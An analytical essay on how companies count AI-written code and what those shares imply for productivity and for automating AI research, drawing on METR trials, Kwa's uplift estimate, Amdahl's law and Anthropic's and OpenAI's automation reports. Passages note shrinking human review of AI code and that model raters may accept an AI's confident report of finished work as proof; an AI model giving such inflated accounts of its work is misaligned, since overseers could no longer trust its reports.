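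Google has documented its autocomplete measure in detail but has published no method for Pichai's company-wide 25%, 50% and 75%. Nadella gave no counting rule for Microsoft's 20% to 30%. Thubron's round-up lists the shares announced by Airbnb, Shopify, DoorDash, Snap and Robinhood, also without counting rules. Chime did specify that its 84% counts "AI-assisted" code, which is closer to the rules that give 65% or 72% in the example than to the rule that gives 40%.

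### Estimates from outside the companies

Researchers without access to a company's logs can examine finished code and estimate how much of it AI wrote. The largest attempt is *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), the *Science* study that put AI's share of American Python functions at 29%. Simone Daniotti, Johannes Wachs, Xiangnan Feng and Frank Neffke trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to recognise AI-written functions and applied it to more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers on GitHub. They also estimated that AI use had raised developers' quarterly output of code by 3.6%, and that the gains went to experienced developers.

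Training a classifier requires examples whose origin is certain. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) report in a preprint of the study that their human examples were mainly functions from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. For the AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. The new function did roughly the same job as the original without copying its wording, so the classifier had to learn differences in style rather than subject matter.

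The classifier scored 0.964 for area under the ROC curve on functions that it had not seen in training. This means that it would rate a random AI-written function as more likely to be AI's work than a random human-written one about 96% of the time. That is a strong result, but the test was simpler than real use because every function was written entirely by a person or entirely by a machine. The 100 rewritten lines in the example fit neither group. Newer models may also write in a style that was not in the classifier's training data.

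The headlines were less precise than the study. Complexity Science Hub, the researchers' institute, published its announcement, *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, in 2026, but the data stop at the end of 2024, before most developers had used a coding agent. The title also refers to software in general, while the figure is for Python functions on GitHub. The announcement variously describes the 29% as code that AI generated, code "relying on AI" and functions that people created with AI's support. These would be different rows of the table in the 1,000-line example.

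The study's comparison between countries could interest a government more than the American figure. Complexity Science Hub puts the shares at 24% in France, 23% in Germany, 20% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China. The Chinese figure needs particular care because, as Daniotti and colleagues point out, Chinese programmers also use Gitee, a rival to GitHub that the study doesn't cover, and the data end before the release of DeepSeek's breakthrough models made strong domestic AI easier to get. About eighteen months later, JetBrains found that 32% to 35% of developers in China, Japan and South Korea reported that agents generated over 80% of their code, compared with around 16% in Europe and the UK. The two sources measure different things, so it isn't clear how much of the reversal is real. Still, by 2026 the GitHub figures were weak evidence that China was far behind.

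Surveys can cover private code, but they depend on people's impressions. Sonar surveyed 1,149 people in October 2025 and asked what percentage of the code they had committed was "generated or significantly assisted by AI tools". The 979 who answered gave an average of 42%. Respondents put the share at 6% for 2023 and 19% for 2024, and expected 55% in 2026 and 65% in 2027. All five numbers come from the same survey, so the reported growth since 2023 depends on people's memories of how they worked two years earlier.

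Sonar surveyed only people who had used AI for work within the past year, which makes the average too high for developers as a whole. It also recruited partly among its own customers and followers, whom it thanks in *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!*. The survey's wording covers code that AI assisted with as well as code it generated, but Sonar omits this distinction in its own summary, which states that AI "accounts for 42% of committed code". Committed code also hasn't necessarily been reviewed, and only 48% of respondents completely agreed that they always check AI-written code before committing it.

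JetBrains asked a better question in its survey of over 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. It had them split the previous month's work code between code that agents had fully generated, code they had written with some AI assistance, and code they had written alone. The averages were about 47%, 38% and 27%, which add up to 112%. The total exceeds 100% because developers chose from ranges such as 1–20%, and JetBrains counted each range as its midpoint. For example, a developer whose true split was 90%, 8% and 2% would choose 81–99%, 1–20% and 1–20%, which JetBrains would count as 90%, 10.5% and 10.5%, or 111% in all. Scaling the averages down to add up to 100% gives roughly 42% for agents, 34% for assisted code and 24% for unaided code.

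By that count, AI had some part in about three quarters of the code, well above the 55% that Sonar's respondents had predicted for 2026. Part of the difference must come from wording, since "some" assistance covers more code than "significant" assistance. JetBrains' categories also have no obvious place for code that an agent drafted and a person then reworked, so one developer might call it assisted and another might call it the agent's.

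JetBrains weights its answers by region, employment status, programming language and familiarity with its products, so its sample is probably more representative than Sonar's. In the methodology for its 2025 survey, it warned that unexpected fluctuations could remain despite the weighting. The 2025 results also can't serve as an earlier data point in the same series, because they count people who use AI. heise online's *TypeScript on the rise, PHP matures* reports that 85% of the 24,534 respondents used AI tools regularly that year and 62% relied on at least one assistant. A developer who accepts one suggestion a day is included in the 85%, although AI may be writing hardly any of her code.

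Even if every developer answered accurately, a survey would differ from a company's count, because it averages developers' percentages while the company adds up code. If one engineer merges 1,000 lines, 90% of them from AI, and another merges 100 lines, 10% of them from AI, the average of their answers is 50%, but AI wrote 910 of the 1,100 lines, or 83%. If heavy users of agents also merge the most code, which seems likely, surveys will give lower figures than company counts.

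None of these studies can confirm what happens inside a particular company. Daniotti and colleagues looked only at public projects. To estimate the economic value of AI-written code, the 2025 preprint assumes that private projects use AI at similar rates, but does not test this. The preprint describes its estimate of around 30% as "remarkably similar" to what Google and Microsoft had claimed. But a share of Python functions is hard to compare with Google's unpublished count, and Google's own autocomplete measure is close to 30% only when pasted text is included. With pasted text excluded, the figure for March 2025 was 70.6%.

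Surveys cover private code, but their respondents are anonymous and work for thousands of employers, so they can at most show whether a company's claim is unusual. Anthropic's claim of more than 80% for its merged code as a whole is unusual. Only about 22% of the developers in JetBrains' survey reported that agents wrote more than 80% of their code, rising to 32% among those who mainly used Claude Code. This suggests that Anthropic's staff rely on Claude Code more heavily than most of its customers do. That is believable because Anthropic makes the tool, particularly if a few very heavy users merge much of the code, but the only direct evidence is Anthropic's own count.

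## Does a higher share mean that more work gets done?

Suppose Ruth writes 100 lines of code a week. Her firm gives her a coding agent, which adds another 900 lines a week while she keeps writing her 100. AI's share of her code goes from zero to 90%. If the agent's lines are as useful as hers, her output is now ten times what it was. If each of them is worth only a twentieth of one of hers, the 900 lines are worth 45 of hers, and her output is 1.45 times what it was.

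Agents make it easy to produce code that nobody would have written by hand, such as code for a chart that one person looks at once. Greenblatt gave this as his reason for guessing, on Redwood Research's blog, that a 90% share would less than double productivity.

Daniel, by contrast, used to write 1,000 lines a week by hand, and his firm needed all of them. An agent now writes 900 of those lines with the same quality. His AI share is also 90%, but the firm has no more code than before, only most of Daniel's week freed up. The firm may get a lot more done if he spends that time on design work, but it gets nothing extra if he spends it watching the agent.

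The value of the code, compared with its value before AI, is the same formula for both of them:

*M* × [(1 − *s*) + *s* × *v*]

Here *M* is the amount of code now as a multiple of the amount before AI, *s* is the AI share, and *v* is the value of an AI-written line relative to a human-written one. Ruth's result is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 1.45. Daniel's is 1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 1) = 1, plus any work he does in the time he saves. A company that announces its code share discloses *s* but not *M* or *v*.

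### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Anthropic has also published a figure for *M*. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged on average eight times as many lines per day as they had before coding agents. Anthropic describes the baseline as 2024 in one place and as 2021 to 2025 in another, which makes some difference because lines per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025.

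We can use both numbers to work out roughly which of the two programmers Anthropic resembles. Suppose an engineer used to merge 100 lines and now merges 800. At a share of 80%, Claude wrote 640 of them. Even if 100 of those replaced everything the engineer used to write, the other 540 are additional. So the share at Anthropic has risen mainly because AI added code, as Ruth's did.

Additional code can still be valuable. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years for the job, so probably nobody would have done it.

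Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with using no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

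### Kwa's argument from lines to uplift

Uplift is how much more or faster people work with AI than without it. Thomas Kwa works at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In a July essay, Kwa (2026) tried to estimate the uplift of Anthropic's researchers from the eightfold figure. By his definition, an uplift of 2 means that AI is as useful as making every researcher twice as fast at everything.

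He begins by assuming that a line of code in 2026 is as good and as concise as a line from before 2025. He also assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI speeds up nothing else they do. He then needs a rule for how code and other work combine into research. The simplest is the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard tool in economics. It gives

uplift = *M*^*β* = 8^0.5 = 2.83

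where *β* is the share of time that went on coding before AI. Uplift is much less than eight because the researchers have eight times the code but no more of anything else.

Kwa assumed that coding took 50% of the time because that was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he thinks a fuller analysis should vary the figure. The same formula gives an uplift of 1.87 if coding took 30% of the time and 4.29 if it took 70%. The uplift falls below 2 if coding took less than a third of the time.

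His next step is to relax the rule for combining the two kinds of work. They might be complements, like left and right shoes, so that extra code is of little use without extra thinking. Or they might be substitutes, like butter and margarine. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which is low for complements and high for substitutes. The more general formula is

uplift = [*β* × *g*^(*σ*−1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ*−1))

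where *g* is how many times faster people code per hour. Kwa doesn't know *g*. But if researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done, then *M* = *g*^*σ* ÷ uplift^(*σ*−1), and he can solve for both unknowns at each value of *σ*.

| Elasticity (*σ*) | Coding speed-up needed for eightfold code | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
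| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes from row to row. If code and other work are complements, researchers shift time from coding to other work, so they must code far faster to produce eight times as much code. If the two are substitutes, researchers spend more of their time coding and need only a modest speed-up. The stability is partly luck, because the effect of *σ* nearly cancels out when *M* is close to *e*² (about 7.4), and *M* here is 8.

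Kwa dismisses the top row because he doesn't believe Anthropic's researchers spend only 3.5% of their time coding. Perfect complements are impossible in his model because, even if coding took no time, researchers could at most double their other work and would have no reason to write more than twice as much code.

He then accounts for AI helping more with low-stakes code than with high-stakes code. He assumes that the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code, so if AI made low-stakes coding 8 times faster, it would make high-stakes coding 2 times faster. Under this assumption, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. His overall estimate is about 2.5.

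### Objections to Kwa's estimate

Kwa lists several ways he could be wrong, one of which is that AI may make code wordier. In an early-2025 trial at METR, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the eightfold increase in lines per person shrinks to about 4.4-fold after adjusting for wordiness, and the uplift drops to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that the effect is much bigger than that, because he thinks AI already wrote most of the code by the end of 2025, and most of the increase came later. Lines per person had reached 2.5 times the old level by then, and rose to 5.8 and 8 times in the next two quarters. Newer models also don't seem to him much wordier than the ones they replaced.

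Researchers may also be writing code that is barely useful. For example, Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. He argues that even this code has a minimum value. If a job would take 25 hours by hand and one hour with AI, someone who chooses it over an hour of ordinary coding must think it is worth at least that hour. Code that would take an hour to write by hand is then worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as an hour of ordinary coding. This minimum is slightly below the twentieth in Ruth's example, so it doesn't rule out a case like hers.

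This reasoning only works if people choose sensibly, and Kwa admits they may not. Writing code with an agent can be fun, and people may do more of it than the research needs.

Nate Rush, also at METR, thinks that an uplift of 2 is plausible but that Kwa relies too heavily on one metric. Rush points out that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it is nearly worthless, Anthropic has only about 2.5 times as much real code. Kwa's simplest formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6.

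A reader of the essay commented that much of the new code may be for products such as Claude Code. I think this is the hardest problem for the essay, though Kwa touches on it in a footnote.

Such code may earn the company money while doing little for research. The eightfold figure covers everyone at Anthropic who contributes code, so Kwa's estimate holds for researchers only if their code grew about as fast, and was about as useful, as the company's code overall.

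Research needs computing power as well as labour, so even a labour uplift of 2.83 would make AI progress at Anthropic less than 2.83 times as fast. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt in which progress depends on labour to the power of 0.55 and computing power to the power of 0.45. If computing power stays the same, multiplying labour by 2.83 makes progress 1.77 times as fast. That fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress.

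### METR's trials with developers

A randomised trial avoids many of these assumptions because chance decides when people may use AI. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with experienced open-source developers, allowing AI on some tasks and forbidding it on others. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026), although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have changed so much since then that the slowdown is mostly of historical interest, but the gap between the developers' estimates and the measured times is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

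METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had also taken part in the first. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no change, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

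METR still thinks that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put people off. Some participants ran several agents at once and struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the speed-up and very weak evidence of its size. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is firmer and credits recent models with "material acceleration", but it also describes the trial method as unreliable.

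The alternatives also have weaknesses. METR (2026) surveyed people about how much AI had increased the value of their work, and they put the increase at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgements, gave the lowest answers of any group. METR (2026) also had an AI model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff and estimate how long the tasks would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. But these estimates cover only tasks that people chose to give to the agent, including any they would never have done by hand.

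### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses company-wide records from a mid-sized software firm, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's technology chief told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year, with no limit on their use of AI tools. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Over the same period, the share of pull requests that the company labelled as created by AI rose from almost nothing to about 90%.

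At 90%, AI accounted for about 40 of each developer's 44 monthly pull requests, and the developer for about 4. Developers used to open about 21 each, so AI took over roughly 17 of those, as it did for Daniel, and added roughly 23 more, as it did for Ruth. These figures are approximate because He and colleagues don't know exactly how the company applied its label.

AI may not have caused the whole increase. To separate its effect from everything else that changed at the company, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of developers whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level, with a jump of about 12% at the start and a larger gain that grew with use. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the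 tools, and productive people may have used them more. Two methods that compared adopters only with developers who hadn't yet started gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, and the 18% estimate was not statistically significant.

The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests overall. The gain was much larger in newer projects (44%) than in those from before 2022 (12%, not statistically significant). He and colleagues consider the company close to a best case and warn against treating its results as typical.

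### From written code to released software

A pull request is still some way from a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and measured what happened at each stage after they took up AI tools. They matched each one with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because people in the same year might be using AI without leaving any trace. Adding up the effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone gives these totals:

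| Stage | Multiple of the level before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. The release figure leaves out agents that work alone, since they can't publish a release themselves. The averages also give every developer equal weight, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% increase. Among the most active quarter of developers, who are probably more like engineers at an AI company, the three effects on commits add up to about 90%.

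Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the human effort that each stage requires. Someone has to fit the lines into a working change, review it and decide when the product is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of about 0.25 between the output of one stage and the effort that goes into the next, which makes the two strong complements. The estimate suggests a tension with Kwa's argument, although his *σ* is a different quantity. If coding and other research work were such strong complements, people in his model would have to code more than 250 times as fast to produce eight times the code. Either coding and other research work substitute for each other more easily than the stages of software production do, or Anthropic's staff are writing a lot of code that the rational researchers in Kwa's model wouldn't write.

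Not many people have used the extra software so far. The number of new apps on Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The new apps may be worse, or people may have no time to discover them. Neither problem applies directly to an AI laboratory, where a script can be useful to one researcher without becoming a product.

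### Where the extra code queues

A laboratory is likely to run into the same limit first in code review. If a team's reviewers can read 20 pull requests a day, and agents raise the number its engineers open from 20 a day to 40, then 100 will be waiting after five working days. The team can move people from writing to reviewing, read less carefully, or let AI do some of the reviewing.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a review comment written by a person fell from 39% to 21%. When people did review AI-authored changes, those changes took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge than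 other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

The company didn't roll back a larger share of its changes, which is reassuring. But a mistake only leads to a rollback if somebody notices it, and code that is hard to maintain can cause trouble much later.

Something similar seems to be happening at organisations that build AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the repositories of 224 of them. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers left 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024. The figure for other changes was 46%, so AI-written code can't fully explain the decline. Wordier code would also lower comments per line, even if reviewers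 were just as careful.

Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck there too. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes, and Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. If AI review becomes good enough to remove the bottleneck, Anthropic could get much more done without any change in the share of its code written by AI.

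### What the share says about output

In spring 2026, AI wrote more than 80% of the merged lines at Anthropic and about 90% of the pull requests at the company in He and colleagues' study. Lines per engineer had grown eightfold at Anthropic, while pull requests per developer had only doubled at the other company. Even allowing for the different units, the share is not a useful guide to how much output grew.

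The same problem appears at lower shares. Daniotti and colleagues attributed 29% of American Python functions to AI, and this share was associated with an estimated rise in output of only 3.6%. If all those functions had been added to what people were already writing, the number of functions would have risen by 41%. Most of them probably replaced code that people would otherwise have written, although the comparison is inexact because the 3.6% measures contributions of code, not functions.

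A company's code share is the percentage of whatever the company counted that AI drafted. A high share suggests that the staff find the tools useful, but the developers in METR's first trial also found them useful while working more slowly with them. The share alone doesn't show that output has gone up, let alone by how much.

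## How much AI research is automated where AI writes nearly all the code?

Using the code share as an indicator of research automation requires a second inference, from "AI writes the code" to "AI does the research." Even if all the extra code at AI companies were useful, a government worried about automated research would still need to know who decided what the code was for.

Experts disagree about how much AI research is automated where AI writes nearly all the code. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on a workshop it held in July 2025, describes how some observers take the growing use of AI in research at leading companies as evidence that fully automated research is coming, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. An AI-written share of code above 90% is consistent with either view. The disagreement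 is about how much of the research consists of coding and how much of the rest AI has taken on.

### Amdahl's law

A researcher who works 40 hours a week might spend 16 of them (40%) on coding and the other 24 on reading, choosing experiments, watching them run, interpreting the results and talking to colleagues. If an agent makes her coding three times as fast, the coding takes 5 hours and 20 minutes and everything else still takes 24 hours. She finishes the same week's work in 29 hours and 20 minutes, so she is 1.36 times as fast overall. Even if the agent made coding instant, she would still need the 24 hours, so she would be at most 1.67 times as fast.

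Let *p* be the share of her time that went on coding and *s* the factor by which coding speeds up. Work that used to take one unit of time now takes 1 − *p* for everything else, plus *p*/*s* for the coding. So

speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who used the same reasoning in the 1960s to show how little a computer gains from extra processors if part of a job can't be split between them. As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − *p*).

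| Share of time spent coding | Coding 3 times as fast | Coding 10 times as fast | Coding instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.36 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.67 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 80% | 2.14 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

AI could be writing every line of code in all twelve cases. The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much of the job was coding or how much faster the coding gets, and the speed-up depends on both.

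The same arithmetic applies to the agents. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as reporting that Claude spends about 80% of its working sessions "idly waiting for human input". If so, eliminating the waits would let Claude finish its sessions five times as fast, while making Claude infinitely fast would speed them up only 1.25 times. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic calls its shortage of human code reviewers a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

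Pistillo and colleagues argue that companies will therefore feel growing pressure to automate the work people still do. The formula supports this argument, since making 40% of the work instant gives a speed-up of 1.67, while 60% gives 2.5 and 80% gives 5. So a company that has already automated its coding may gain more from automating the next task than it gained from coding.

### Where the formula goes wrong

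Amdahl's law assumes that people go on doing the same work in the same proportions. But a researcher who codes three times as fast might test three versions of an idea where she used to test one. Kwa's uplift formula allows for this through *σ*, which measures how easily extra code can stand in for other work. Amdahl's law is the case where *σ* is 0 and code can't replace other work at all. If coding took 40% of the time and becomes three times as fast, the uplift is 1.36 when *σ* is 0, 1.55 when it is 1 and 1.8 when it is 2. The uplift has no ceiling once *σ* reaches 1, so 1.67 is a limit only if extra code is a poor substitute for other work.

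AI also helps with work other than coding. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorted the output of the company's coding agents into six phases of AI R&D defined by the research organisation Epoch AI: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January the agents mainly produced research and infrastructure code. By August their output had grown in every category, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments saw attendance drop, and one team stopped holding them. But high-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output.

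With several stages, the overall speed-up is one divided by the sum of each stage's share of the time over its own speed-up. Suppose coding takes 40% of the time and becomes 10 times as fast. Running experiments takes 20% and becomes 3 times as fast, analysis takes 20% and becomes twice as fast, and choosing what to do takes the last 20% and gets no faster. The overall speed-up is then 2.46. If AI had helped only with coding, it would be 1.56, but the company would report the same share of code written by AI.

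Limited computing power can hold research back however fast people work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* combines the formula for labour and computing power that Kwa borrowed with a guess that two thirds of AI progress comes from research and the rest from using more computing power to train models. On these assumptions, the 1.67-fold speed-up from instant coding makes research progress 1.32 times as fast and overall AI progress 1.22 times as fast. The formula raises labour to the power of 0.55, but Redwood also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would make overall progress 1.11 and 1.29 times as fast, respectively.

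OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since it began counting in January 2025, and the number rose along with use of its coding agent, Codex. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot since 2025, so it's unclear how many of the extra experiments were due to Codex.

Better code can also reduce the computing time each experiment needs, which is nearly as good as having more computers. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. People have probably done far more to optimize the code that trains Anthropic's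 largest models than this test program, so Claude should have less waste to remove there.

### Anthropic's automation index

A company can try to measure research automation directly instead of inferring it from code. Anthropic did this in September 2026 with its Anthropic R&D Automation Index. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the index uses a six-step scale developed by Epoch AI, on which AL stands for "automation level". At AL0, AI isn't involved. At AL3 ("AI collaborates"), AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, while people make the decisions and fit the parts together. At AL4 ("AI leads"), AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. At AL5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI system would identify a problem, work out what to do, develop and test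 a solution, and deploy it without any human involvement.

To build the index, Anthropic went through internal records of its work, including Slack messages and other documents, and had its own models rate the work on the scale. By August 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic found no measured area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

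At least 64% of the work (90% minus 26%) was at AL3 and didn't reach AL4. So in the typical piece of AI research at Anthropic that summer, Claude did large parts and a person directed it closely.

If the index is roughly right, Anthropic's researchers began handing over whole tasks only after they had stopped writing most of their own code. In January 2026 a spokesperson put AI's share of the company's code at 70% to 90%, and the next month Claude led less than 1% of its AI R&D. The share of work that Claude led then rose at least 26-fold in half a year. The code share could rise by at most 30 points after January, and it had passed 90% by September.

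The index has several limitations. It can easily miss work that leaves few records, such as an idea someone has on the way home, and people may do most of that work. The models might also overestimate AI's contribution, or treat a confident report of finished work as proof that the work was finished. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of any standard method. If the models made the same mistakes in February as in August, the trend is more reliable than the level. Finally, 26% is an average, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that an average can hide a line of research in which AI leads every task, even though people remain involved in most work elsewhere.

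Pistillo and colleagues report that by November, Anthropic had announced that it might soon meet the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Redwood describes this threshold as a doubling of the overall pace of progress. In April, Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would require roughly ten times the uplift it was then seeing.

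That is a big change in seven months. AI's help may have grown very quickly, or the April estimate may have put a doubling too far off. Redwood argued the latter at the time, because in its model a doubling requires only the equivalent of everyone at the company working about 5.3 times as fast. Its best guess for the actual figure that spring was about 1.55.

A doubling wouldn't mean that people were no longer involved. METR examined Anthropic's internal data that autumn and, in Globaia's summary, attributed the faster pace mainly to AI helping researchers. METR didn't think AI could yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

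### What OpenAI's agents can do alone

OpenAI announced in its September report that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

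The word "intern" seems fair, because over the previous six months more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI also said that it can easily measure how much code its teams produce, but that nobody is sure how this relates to research progress.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, focuses on what agents finish without help. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's headline figures with others from two news articles on the report, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI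 уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories that may include the narrower ones.

| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
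| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

The agents did best at watching training runs, which adds little or no code, and worst at a kind of coding. Suppose an agent writes 500 lines for the system that runs OpenAI's models, gets stuck, and finishes only after an engineer points out the mistake. AI's share of code would include all 500 lines, but it would not count a night the agent spent watching a training run without help.

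OpenAI also warned that part of the improvement since March could come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The rates overstate the progress if researchers learned which tasks agents do badly and stopped delegating them, but understate it if researchers began to hand over harder work.

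In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes the figures from OpenAI and Google as evidence that AI is much less capable in real research than on benchmarks. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, compared with about four hours for Mythos Preview on METR's benchmark. He had already adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for impossible requests and faulty tools.

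Naam's comparison helps correct forecasts that treat benchmark results as a description of ordinary laboratory work. But an 80% success rate is a demanding standard for work that someone will check anyway. An agent that succeeds a third of the time at an eight-hour job can be well worth using if checking takes ten minutes, but much less so if its mistakes are hard to spot.

OpenAI's researchers use agents a lot. The company counts eight hours of continuous agent activity as one agent-workday, and the average per researcher rose from 0.5 agent-workdays in May to 5.7 in October. Pistillo and colleagues give the 5.7 per workday of human labour, but Infobae gives it per calendar day. If Infobae is right and people work five days out of seven, the figure per human workday is about 8.

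OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. A team of ten would then be about as happy with six people and agents as with ten people and no agents. This implies that agents make each person about 1.67 times as productive, assuming the team would otherwise have no coding agents at all. So the researchers valued nearly six agent-workdays at about two thirds of a colleague, which is far less than six colleagues. The question was hypothetical, and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them, but it seems unlikely that they would value help worth six colleagues at only two thirds of one.

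The researchers also said where their main ideas came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited people with all the core ideas they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers working on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights. Another came up with the main idea himself but got it to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea. One interviewee had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in coming up with ideas for long.

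### When nobody has fixed the score in advance

Anthropic's policy paper divides the work of building a model into engineering and research. Anthropic reports that in both, Claude can carry out a task once someone has set the goal, but is still much worse than people at choosing the goal. Its best example is an AI safety project from April 2026 on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

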